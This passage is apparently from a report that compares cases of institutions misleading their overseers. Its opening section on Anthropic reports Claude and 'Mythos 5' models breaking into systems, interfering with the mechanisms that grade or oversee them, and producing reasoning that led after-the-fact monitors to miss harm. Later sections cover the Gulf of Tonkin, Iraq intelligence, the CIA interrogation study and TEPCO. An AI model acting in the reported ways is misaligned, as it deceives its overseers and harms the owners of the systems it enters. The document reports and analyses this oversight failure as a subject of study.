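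The same reasoning could also mislead monitors, which are AI systems that check other models' behaviour. Anthropic tested several kinds to find out whether they would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the targets were simulated and nobody was being harmed.

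On 26 October 2026 Anthropic gave investors a broader warning in its registration statement, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reported that the company had disclosed misbehaviour by AI systems assigned to assess other models. Models, including Anthropic's own, had also tried to interfere with the mechanisms used to grade or oversee them. An evaluation could therefore make a model look safer than it was. Anthropic added that its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour.

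Companies have reason to list risks generously in such filings, because investors may sue a company that omits a danger it knew about. The warning is a poor guide to how often these things happen. Anthropic's account of the monitors that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning is stronger evidence, because it describes what Anthropic tested and which incidents the monitors would have missed.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

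METR's outside review improved the evidence about Anthropic's incidents before METR published anything about it. Anthropic's July search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but, relying on AI agents, had overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August only because they were collecting transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

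Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The wider search makes it less likely that another serious incident went unnoticed, but the result depends partly on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. On paper the terms are much better than those at OpenAI. The initial period is eight weeks instead of two days, with the option to extend it by mutual agreement. METR may read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic also said that it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. (The agreement is separate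 from the company's later plans for evaluators who work inside it permanently.)

As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications included no findings from the investigation into the incidents. METR had released two other studies of Anthropic on 5 November, including the heavily redacted one on the pace of research, which The Indian Express described as separate from the inquiry into hacking. METR had said thorough investigations could take months, so the delay is not suspicious in itself. For now, Anthropic is the only source for both the July explanation and the one that replaced it.

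## Intelligence used to justify war: the Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq

In 1964 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrongly confirmed that a naval attack had taken place. The supposed attack helped to take the United States into the Vietnam War, and the NSA did not release a study showing that it never happened until 2005. Anthropic, by comparison, changed its explanation of Claude's break-ins within months.

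In August 1964 the American destroyer Maddox was collecting intelligence off North Vietnam. Three torpedo boats attacked it on 2 August, which both sides in the later dispute accept. On the night of 4 August the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes the same day. Congress then passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave him a legal basis for using whatever force he wanted in Southeast Asia.

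*Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which Robert Hanyok wrote as an NSA historian in 2001, is the fullest account of the intercepts. He found 122 relevant intelligence products (reports, translations and alerts), while NSA's official version had used fifteen. He concluded that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night of 4 August salvaging two boats damaged two days earlier.

### The intercepts of 4 August

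The destroyers' own evidence was poor. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at radar contacts that kept vanishing, and pilots overhead saw no boats. Officers eventually realised that the sonar reports of torpedoes came from their own ships' sharp turns. Within an hour of the last shots, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, reported many doubts, but officials in Washington had more faith in the intercepts.

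A Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, had warned the destroyers that North Vietnam was planning an operation against them, but the intercepted message behind the warning did not mention a target. Navy analysts in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling, but they gave their report a lower priority, and it came out two hours after the shooting had stopped. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, the post at Phu Bai reported that the torpedo boats in its warning needed a tow.

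That afternoon in Washington, NSA issued a translation that seemed to confirm the attack. It quoted a North Vietnamese naval message about shooting down two planes and sacrificing "two ships". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed five reasons to believe in the attack, and two of them came from this translation. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, had been unsure until he received it. He said on the telephone that it "pins it down better than anything so far" (Hanyok, 2006, *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*).

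NSA's translation had serious faults. It referred to two ships where the navy analysts had written "two comrades", and the message was probably about men lost on 2 August. NSA had also run two separate messages together. The message was time-stamped nearly an hour before the supposed battle ended, so it could not have reported the outcome, but NSA didn't point this out. Nobody has since found the original Vietnamese text in the agency's archives.

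All of this could have been honest error. Perhaps fewer than ten people were handling the crisis at NSA, in shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of the linguists were barely out of language school. One linguist recalled that they were unsure whether the message concerned that night's events, but decided that it did because the times roughly matched.

### What NSA left out afterwards

Hanyok bases his accusation of deliberate skewing mainly on what NSA wrote next. On 6 August it issued a summary claiming the intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought a planned battle. McNamara thought the summary was insufficient. NSA then urgently asked the intercept team on the Maddox for anything that proved the attack had happened, and the team replied within five hours that it had nothing.

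One of the summary's main pieces of evidence was the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". The navy had translated this as an instruction about what a torpedo boat must do "when" its crew met the enemy, and the North Vietnamese had sent it hours after the supposed battle. Another summary described two bombers shadowing the destroyers. In the original report, a merchant ship's crew had seen two single-propeller planes, which were probably American. The NSA normally required such summaries to cite their sources, but these did not, so readers could not easily look up the originals.

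In October NSA completed a longer chronology of the incident. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence products relevant to the supposed attack of 4 August. The chronology used six, all of which could suggest that North Vietnam had hostile intentions. The 53 that NSA left out included the reports on the salvage work and evidence that the North Vietnamese had lost track of the destroyers. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, NSA gave them material from the chronology.

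Leaving out those 53 products was selective presentation on a large scale. Changing "when you meet" to "had met" was worse, because it changed the sentence's meaning. If whoever made the change knew that, it was fabrication. Hanyok could not establish who made the change or why, and he did not accuse anyone at NSA of manufacturing evidence.

The skewed summaries also came too late to cause the air strikes. Johnson relied on the faulty translation, which may have been an honest mistake, when he ordered them. The summaries kept that mistake hidden while Congress was deciding whether to authorise a war.

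### Why Hanyok did not blame an order from above

Hanyok found no memo telling anybody to slant the evidence. He inferred intent because the omissions all favoured the same conclusion and continued into October, when tiredness could no longer explain them. The people involved firmly denied that the administration had pressed them for a particular answer, and he found no evidence to contradict them.

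Hanyok also found little sign that NSA's leaders had taken part. The director was out of town, and mid-level managers ran the crisis team and briefed the Pentagon. They were sure the attack had happened. Some of their analysts were less sure, but those doubts either did not come up in the briefings or received little attention. Hanyok thought the staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it. They could therefore have misled the government about the evidence without meaning to mislead it about what had happened.

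Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy, agreed in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that there had been no second attack but denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He argued that the chronology was an internal history with a small readership, and that Johnson had heard from his advisers about the uncertainty over "comrades". He also suggested that NSA might have destroyed the missing text routinely, to save space.

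Hanyok had good answers to much of this. An August 1964 memo showed that the chronology began as a joint review for the heads of NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. NSA routinely threw away raw material, but the missing items included a formal numbered translation. The adviser who told Johnson that "comrades" might mean boats was wrong about the Vietnamese word.

But Giles also pointed out that NSA had sent the individual reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others as they came in. Hanyok did not directly answer this point in his reply. If Giles was right, officials outside NSA could have found the contradictory evidence, though they would have had to work through dozens of separate reports while NSA's summaries presented the matter as settled. In the same reply, Hanyok called the effort "most likely deliberate", which is slightly more cautious than his original verdict.

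McNamara had unknowingly used the altered intercepts in testimony to Congress. In 2005, he said that nobody had told him about the problem, according to a New York Times article reposted by Açık Radyo as *Vietnam Study, Casting Doubts, Remains Secret*. NSA released Hanyok's study later that year, after a researcher requested it and went to the press. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, cites a report that senior NSA officials had resisted releasing it because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

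### Two claims about Iraq

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. Investigators found no stockpiles of these weapons. The main American assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement that the country's intelligence agencies completed in October 2002. Congress received the classified text, and the public got a shorter white paper.

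The nuclear claim began in early 2001, when US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, as The New York Times reported. Until then the agencies had agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge specialists, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets.

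The estimate gave the CIA's view as the majority position and recorded the dissents about the central piece of evidence, the tubes. The Robb-Silberman commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to study the failure, later found that the nuclear judgement "hinged chiefly" on the tubes, according to excerpts in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*.

Officials revealed little of this dispute in public. In September 2002, before the estimate was finished, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. Bush also linked them to nuclear weapons in his State of the Union address the following January, without mentioning any disagreement. At the United Nations in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell did acknowledge that experts disagreed, but not that the doubters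 included his own department's intelligence bureau.

The claim about biological weapons depended heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency passed his reports on to American analysts. The Robb-Silberman commission found that the agency's human-intelligence service had not tried to check whether he was reliable. Signs of problems with his reporting had appeared well before the October estimate, but the analysts discounted them.

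Shortly before Powell's speech, an American official who had met Curveball raised doubts about using him. A CIA official replied by email that those in charge probably weren't very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about, but that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning" if the doubts were honest. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* found no evidence that anyone had given the warning. Powell told the United Nations about an eyewitness to the mobile laboratories. The eyewitness was Curveball, who turned out to be a fraud. According to The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’*, the commission found that the doubts about him had not reached Powell.

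A member of Congress who read the whole classified estimate could have learned that experts disagreed about the tubes, but would have found no comparable warning about Curveball, because the doubts about him were in emails and conversations.

### How the white paper lost its caveats

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) includes a chapter comparing the classified estimate with the white paper. News coverage reposted by Global Policy Forum and the committee's conclusions, reprinted by the blog Progress Pond, give these examples:

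| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Agencies have "little specific information" | Nothing about the lack of information |
| Aluminium tubes | Dissenting agencies named | Disagreement mentioned, agencies not named |
| Drones | Dissent included | Dissent left out |

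With "we assess" removed, a reader of the white paper could not tell a well-documented fact from an educated guess. The paper also left out the names of the dissenting agencies, so a reader could not know whether "some specialists disagree" meant a few eccentrics or, as was the case for both the tubes and the drones, people widely regarded as the government's leading experts on the subject. Each change looks small and might have had an ordinary reason. An editor might cut "we assess" to shorten a sentence, and the writer of a public paper might think it improper to name agencies.

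The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that in one case the public version contained threatening language absent from the classified one, a difference that shortening does not explain. The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

The agencies started work on the white paper in May 2002, according to the chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* in the Senate report. Congress did not insist on an estimate until September, so the white paper did not begin as a summary of it. The National Security Archive, which published a July draft of the white paper, argued that the public campaign for war came first and the analysis then conformed to it. The dates are consistent with that but don't prove it. The CIA had suspected since 2001, well before work on the white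 paper began, that the tubes were for centrifuges.

### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. It was more careful about the tubes than American officials were, stating that no definitive intelligence showed they were for a nuclear programme. It was much less careful with a report that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The report concerned short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers concluded that Iraq could hit British bases in Cyprus. In his foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

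Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review that reported in July 2004. It found no deliberate distortion, but it criticised the dossier for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was, which could have led readers to think the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. The review also objected to including the 45-minute claim without explaining which weapons it referred to.

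Sir John Chilcot's much longer inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But it concluded that Blair and the dossier had presented the threat with more certainty than the evidence justified. It also blamed the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials responsible for the dossier's assessments, for not telling Blair plainly that the intelligence fell short of "beyond doubt".

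### Where the inquiries differed

None of the inquiries disputed that the intelligence was badly wrong. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quoted the Senate committee's finding that the estimate's conclusions were overstated or lacked support. The committee also concluded that the information available at the time indicated the tubes were for rockets.

Whether politicians had pressured the analysts was harder to settle. In 2004 the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements, although its senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, thought it had understated the pressure. The Robb-Silberman commission also found "no evidence of 'politicization'". An article in Slate called that conclusion laughable and argued that the commission's own account of Iraq's aluminium tubes disproved it.

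The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a foreign-policy research organisation, drew attention to the commission's account, near the end of its section on Iraq, of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. This is strong evidence that the CIA punished people for correcting it. It is weaker evidence about the October 2002 estimate, because the commission described one of the analysts making his case in late 2003, after the invasion. But the commission accepted that analysts worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism. That atmosphere could have influenced them without anyone asking for a different answer, and an investigator looking for orders or threats would not have found any.

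The American inquiries also differed in what they were allowed to investigate. Media Matters (2006), a liberal press-monitoring group, pointed out that the Robb-Silberman commission had said it was "not authorized" to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Supporters of the war nevertheless cited the commission's report as proof that Bush had not misled anyone. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident could be misread in a similar way, because OpenAI's conduct was outside its scope.

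The Senate committee finished comparing the speeches with the intelligence only in June 2008, when Bush had already been re-elected and was in his last year in office. Crail reported in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that several specific claims by the administration had lacked support at the time. On the nuclear programme, the committee found that officials' statements had generally matched the agencies' majority view but had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed. Officials had presented the intelligence selectively, and the estimate they relied on was itself wrong. Some Republicans joined the Democrats in approving the report, according to 6abc's *White House misused intelligence* (2008), so the findings were not purely partisan.

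### The accusation against US Central Command

After Iraq, claims that officials had slanted intelligence were easy to believe. In May 2015, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts complained about senior intelligence officers at US Central Command, which was running the war against Islamic State. The analysts implied that the officers had changed assessments to make Iraqi forces look stronger and Islamic State less threatening, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’* (2017).

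The Defense Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct in the department and reports to both its leaders and Congress, assigned about 30 people to the case. ClearanceJobs (2017) reported that they included intelligence analysts, computer forensics specialists and statisticians, and evaluated 15.35 terabytes of data. They conducted more than 150 interviews with 120 witnesses inside and outside the command. The reporter Terri Moon Cronk wrote that they also examined the specific intelligence products that the complainants and witnesses had raised.

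Asking for specific products mattered because an accusation such as "they always made it sound better" is almost impossible to test. Once a complainant names a report, investigators can look for its drafts, find out who changed a sentence and ask that person why. A change that followed new evidence is ordinary editing, but if a manager kept removing bad news without a reason, the investigators would have a pattern like the one Hanyok found at NSA.

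The inspector general did not substantiate the accusation. Very few of the 120 witnesses alleged that anyone had falsified intelligence. The acting inspector general, Glenn Fine, testified that those witnesses had not identified a product containing false facts or analysis, and that his team had not found one, Courthouse News reported. That alone would not clear the officers, because a slanted report can consist entirely of true statements. But the investigation also covered claims that they had distorted, delayed or suppressed intelligence, and found no senior official who had deliberately done so.

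The result is harder to accept at first because about half of the command's analysts believed their superiors were deliberately distorting their work, according to The Washington Times (2017). Such widespread concern is a good reason to investigate, but the analysts don't all count as independent witnesses. Some may have seen a manager soften one of their own reports, while others may only have heard about it from colleagues. Sutskever's memo about Altman had the same weakness.

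The inspector general attributed much of the distrust to a more ordinary problem, managers who communicated badly and were sometimes aloof. As a result, analysts often had to guess why their drafts had changed, and an analyst who is given no reason for an edit may well suspect a political one. The unclassified report made 29 recommendations, including better feedback for analysts.

The investigation took twenty months. The investigators could not rule out that some managers had preferred good news, but they had checked the accusation against the command's own records and interviewed the people involved within two years of the complaint. Hanyok, by contrast, started decades after the events, and the Vietnamese text he most needed was missing.

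## What the CIA told its overseers about interrogation

The inspector general who cleared Central Command's intelligence officers had their records and their testimony. Senate staff who investigated the CIA's treatment of terrorism suspects had far more records but interviewed none of the officers involved, and people still disagree about how much the staff proved.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons overseas and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. Interrogators slammed detainees against walls, kept them awake for up to 180 hours and waterboarded some of them, pouring water over a cloth on the face to make them feel that they were drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the fullest account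 of what the agency told the rest of the government about the program. The full study, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, remains classified, and only a summary is public.

### Who had to agree

Torture is a federal crime, so CIA officers wanted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to confirm that the techniques were lawful. In 2002 its lawyers relied on the CIA's description of the prisoner and of what interrogators would do to him. By 2005 they were also relying on the CIA's examples of attacks it said the techniques had prevented, and they found the techniques lawful partly on the grounds that using them had produced "otherwise unavailable intelligence" that saved lives. The lawyers did not check any of this independently.

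The CIA needed the White House to support the programme as policy. When it asked for renewed approval in July 2003, it warned that ending the programme would "result in loss of life, possibly extensive". Its records indicate that no CIA officer briefed President George W. Bush on the specific techniques until April 2006, after interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees who would undergo them. Bush wrote in his autobiography that he had personally approved the techniques in 2002. John Rizzo, a former acting general counsel of the CIA, disputes Bush's account in his own memoir, and the agency admits that its records on the subject are incomplete.

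The White House also had specifics of the interrogations withheld from the secretaries of state and defence until September 2003. According to one CIA email, the White House feared that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, would "blow his stack" if he found out.

Congress could restrict the CIA's interrogation techniques or cut its budget. The CIA first briefed the Senate committee's two leaders in September 2002, after interrogators had used the techniques. The committee's Republican minority objected that interrogators had used them during the August recess, in a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel (2014). The recess may explain a delay of a few weeks, but the CIA didn't brief the other members until 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 detainees had entered CIA custody. Congress later voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation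 methods in the Army's field manual, and Bush vetoed the bill in March 2008.

The CIA told its own inspector general's office about the programme only after a detainee had died, by which time it had held at least 22 people. The inspector general's May 2004 review repeated inaccurate claims from CIA staff about how well the techniques worked. Later readers could have mistaken those claims for independent findings.

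### Abu Zubaydah's rank

The CIA took its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, into custody in March 2002. On 1 August the Justice Department approved ten interrogation techniques for use on him. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) states that he had risen to be the "third or fourth man" in al-Qaeda and had helped plan the September 11 attacks. It also records that his interrogators were "certain" he was withholding information about future attacks.

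The lawyers took his rank from a psychological assessment by the CIA. The Office of Legal Counsel's *ACLU 2004 Remand Documents*, a list of released documents, includes a fax dated 24 July 2002 about this assessment. The lawyers protected themselves by writing that they understood the CIA had no facts contrary to those in the opinion, and that their advice might not apply if the facts changed.

The Senate committee traced the claim about Abu Zubaydah's rank to a single source, who had since retracted it. Several senior CIA officers knew of the retraction, and the agency's counterterrorism lawyers received it by email on 10 July, two weeks before the fax. In 2006 CIA analysts wrote that early reporting had "miscast" him as a senior al-Qaeda lieutenant.

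The CIA argued that it had other reports showing he was dangerous, close to al-Qaeda's leaders and familiar with its operations, whatever his formal rank. That is a reasonable argument for capturing and questioning him, but not for giving lawyers a specific rank that the agency had reason to doubt. It is unclear whether the person who prepared the lawyers' assessment had seen the retraction. If they had, they presented the evidence selectively by leaving it out. If they had not, the omission may have been an honest error, even though colleagues knew the claim about his rank was doubtful.

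The claim that Abu Zubaydah would not talk was also doubtful. He had told FBI agents soon after his capture that he intended to cooperate, and the CIA later described some of his early information as "vital". That summer the agency kept him in isolation for 47 days without questioning him, so it is hard to know what he would have told interrogators then.

A correct account of his rank might not have changed the lawyers' answer, because the torture law depends on how much pain interrogators intend to inflict, not on the prisoner's importance. His supposed importance mattered more to a companion opinion of the same date, in which the lawyers argued that necessity or self-defence might justify methods that would otherwise be criminal.

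Some of the CIA's other assurances directly concerned harm. The agency told the lawyers that it would not substantially repeat the techniques and would make sure they did not aggravate the wound Abu Zubaydah had suffered during his capture. But on 18 July, two weeks before the opinion, CIA headquarters had instructed staff that interrogation would take "precedence" over his medical care. The wound deteriorated. Interrogators also used the techniques repeatedly for days or weeks at a time, and during one waterboarding he became "completely unresponsive".

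The promise about repetition was a forecast, and the people who made it may have believed it. The promise about his wound is harder to excuse because the contrary instruction already existed. The CIA rarely told the Justice Department when it found that earlier information was wrong. It also applied the opinion to other detainees, although the lawyers had written it about one man. The Office of Legal Counsel later rescinded the opinion.

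### The dirty bomb plot

The CIA often cited the case of José Padilla, an American the FBI arrested at a Chicago airport in May 2002. Officials said he had planned to set off a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. *Key Intelligence and Reporting Derived from Abu Zubaydah and Khalid Shaykh Muhammad*, a CIA chart released in 2021, credits Abu Zubaydah with the lead. The Justice Department's lawyers repeated the claim in their May 2005 opinion, in a passage on what Abu Zubaydah had revealed once interrogators used the enhanced techniques.

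The dates do not fit this account. The Los Angeles Times (2014) pointed out that the authorities arrested Padilla three months before the CIA began harsh interrogations of Abu Zubaydah. Abu Zubaydah had told FBI agents about Padilla in April.

The CIA nevertheless maintained that harsh interrogation had produced the lead, India TV reported. It cited sleep deprivation, which interrogators had used on Abu Zubaydah in the spring, before the Justice Department approved the list of techniques. The August opinion confirms this by referring to an earlier period of 72 hours without sleep. The committee replied that he had been able to sleep shortly before he mentioned Padilla, and that the FBI agents questioning him were trying to build rapport. The records don't show whether earlier exhaustion influenced him. But even on the CIA's account, waterboarding could not have produced the lead, because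 interrogators didn't use it until months later.

The plot was also far less dangerous than it sounded. It was based partly on a satirical internet article with instructions for enriching uranium by swinging it in a bucket. The CIA eventually conceded that it had cited this "infeasible" plot for too long. It also noted in its own chart that other detainees later described a different plan, for Padilla and an associate to blow up apartment buildings.

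A jury convicted Padilla in 2007 of conspiring to commit murder overseas, but prosecutors never charged him with the bomb plot. He may well have been worth arresting, but an official deciding whether to keep waterboarding people needed to know that waterboarding had not led to his arrest.

### Checking 20 claims against six million pages

The committee began its work after learning in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. CIA director Michael Hayden assured members that the written cables were a "more than adequate representation" of the tapes. Staff started with those cables and eventually reviewed more than six million pages, including emails, briefing notes and intelligence reports.

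Staff chose 20 of the successes that the CIA had cited most often or most prominently. The CIA said that it had obtained the information behind them as a result of the techniques and could not have obtained it elsewhere. To test these claims with dated documents, staff had to establish when the CIA first received each piece of information, what interrogators had done to the detainee by then, and whether another source had already supplied it.

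None of the 20 examples showed that the techniques had produced the success. In some, nothing the detainee said during or after the techniques was connected to the success. In the others, the detainee had either given the information before interrogators used the techniques or confirmed something that US agencies already knew. The CIA had consistently left the other sources out of its accounts, so a reader could easily believe that the successes depended entirely on the interrogations.

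This method is powerful because it does not require knowing what the authors were thinking. An outside reviewer could also use it on a risk report, if they could match each claim to the dated results behind it. But it depends on complete records, and the CIA's had gaps. The waterboarding that left Abu Zubaydah unresponsive appeared in internal emails but not in the cables that Hayden had called adequate. Recordings of a 21-hour period that included two waterboarding sessions were already missing when the inspector general reviewed the tapes. The White House also withheld about 9,400 documents while it considered a claim of executive privilege.

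The records also show how the CIA had counted its prisoners. Hayden told the committee in February 2008 that the agency had held "fewer than a hundred people". An internal review later that year found at least 112. In January 2009 the officer who briefed Hayden on the result wrote in an email to himself that Hayden had told him to keep the total at 98 and "pick whatever date i needed to make that happen".

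The CIA replied that the difference was too small to matter and that some early prisoners may not have belonged to the programme. The committee answered that the figure of 112 already excluded nearly all of those prisoners. The email does not show that Hayden lied in 2008, because his testimony came before the review. It is also one officer's account of a conversation. If it is accurate, the director had chosen an answer and asked a subordinate to find a method that produced it, which is a clear case of shaping. Presenting 98 as the true total after that would have been fabrication.

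### What survives the objections

The committee approved the study in December 2012 by nine votes to six. The committee's Republican vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, called the study "ideologically motivated" in the *Chambliss Statement on the CIA Interrogation Report*. He and five colleagues had "no doubt" that the detention programme had saved lives and played a vital role in weakening al-Qaeda, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Republican Senate report* (2015). But Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) described their views as a critique of the study, not a separate investigation.

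John Brennan, who became CIA director in 2013, had privately called the study a "prosecutor's brief", according to the minority views quoted in MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014) reports that he admitted the CIA had made mistakes but denied that it had "systematically and intentionally misled" anyone about the programme's effectiveness. He also complained that the committee had not interviewed any of the officers involved.

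The committee at first had a good reason not to interview CIA staff. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation, and the CIA would not compel its staff to give interviews that might put them in legal danger. Committee staff instead used interviews by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history programme. But the investigation ended in August 2012, and the committee could have tried to interview some of the main participants before it finished revising its study in April 2014.

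The lack of interviews barely weakens the findings about dates and numbers. An officer might have pointed to a document that the staff had overlooked, but no one's recollection could change the fact that Padilla was arrested before August 2002. The CIA also had a chance to correct such errors in 2013, when it commented on the study and then met committee staff. Its main replies on Padilla and the number of detainees were about how to interpret the facts.

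Interviews would have mattered much more for establishing intent. The committee could have asked who read the email about Abu Zubaydah's rank and whether that person also worked on the material for the Justice Department. Without those answers, the committee showed that the CIA had repeatedly given overseers false information, but not that particular officers knew it was false. But honest error is a weak explanation for the whole pattern, because several CIA officers noticed inaccuracies in the agency's claims and the agency did not correct them.

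Interviews might also have strengthened the committee's case. Supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing, so the files probably understate the disagreement. The CIA also kept no detailed records of its early briefings to the committee's leaders. Findings about what those leaders heard are therefore weaker than findings about written claims.

The committee's broadest conclusion, that the techniques were "not an effective means of acquiring intelligence", is harder to prove, because documents can't show what each detainee would have said under different treatment. Brennan called the effect of the techniques "unknowable". Seven of the 39 detainees produced no intelligence reports, and the other 32 produced at least some. Several gave accurate information before the techniques or without them, and several invented things under pressure.

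That admission weakens the CIA's case more than the committee's, because for years the agency had told its overseers that the techniques worked, although it had never carried out a credible evaluation. Two senior officers who reviewed the programme decided that a proper test would break federal rules on human experiments, yet still called the programme a "success". In 2005 the CIA asked two outsiders to look at it. One admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge the techniques and relied heavily on the staff who ran the programme, but he called it a "great success". The other found "no objective way" to tell whether the techniques worked.

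Some of the people assessing the programme also profited from it. Two contract psychologists devised the techniques, used them on detainees and helped to evaluate the results. The company they founded in 2005 received $81 million from the CIA.

### The search of the committee's files

The CIA had insisted that committee staff read its records in a building it leased, on computers it supplied. (METR's investigators accepted a similar dependence when they worked at OpenAI's offices.) The CIA had agreed to stay out of the staff's own part of the network. In a Senate speech in March 2014, the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, accused the agency of breaking that agreement.

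Feinstein said that in 2010 the CIA had removed roughly 900 documents or pages that it had already given the staff, and that it later apologised. She also said Brennan told her in January 2014 that CIA personnel had searched the committee's side of the network to learn how staff had obtained drafts of an internal CIA review of the same records. She said these drafts supported some of the committee's findings, which the CIA was disputing in its official response.

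The CIA regarded the drafts as privileged and suspected that the staff had obtained them improperly. Its acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. Feinstein replied that the staff had found the drafts with a search tool the CIA had provided. Brennan publicly dismissed the accusation that the agency had hacked into Senate computers.

In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees (two lawyers and three technical staff) had improperly gained access to the committee's files. He also found that the criminal referral was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to Feinstein and Chambliss. A review board Brennan appointed later recommended no punishment, partly because the two sides had never clearly settled the rules for the shared network. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side.

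The committee had approved its study more than a year before the 2014 search, so the search could not have influenced the original findings. It was still a serious breach, because an agency that can see which documents investigators have opened can work out what they suspect and prepare an answer. If it can also delete documents, it can change what the investigators find. As a precaution, committee staff had already moved a printed copy of part of the internal review to a safe in the Senate, because the CIA had destroyed evidence about the programme before.

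## TEPCO's withheld tsunami estimate and falsified inspection records

Managers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) withheld an alarming and fairly careful calculation from their regulator for almost three years, whereas the CIA gave its overseers untrue claims. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) received the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

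TEPCO had also falsified inspection records at its reactors. It admitted this in 2002, two years after an inspector reported the falsification to the government.

### How TEPCO arrived at 15.7 metres

The fullest account of the estimate is in a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's interim report, the Cabinet Secretariat's *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項* (on preventing accidents and limiting damage). When TEPCO applied to build the plant's six reactors, between 1966 and 1972, it planned for the sea to reach 3.122 metres above the local reference level, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO put the emergency seawater pumps, which the reactors needed for cooling, on ground 4 metres high. The reactor buildings stood at 10 metres, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*.

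In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights. TEPCO applied it, got 5.4 to 5.7 metres and raised some of its pump motors. The method started from past tsunamis with reliably recorded heights, so it ignored any larger ones that predated such records. The society did not warn users about this. The power industry had started the project, and TEPCO staff helped prepare the committee's papers.

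That July, however, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government research body, concluded that an earthquake like the one that caused the 1896 Sanriku tsunami could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the offshore trench, including the part off Fukushima, where there was no record of one.

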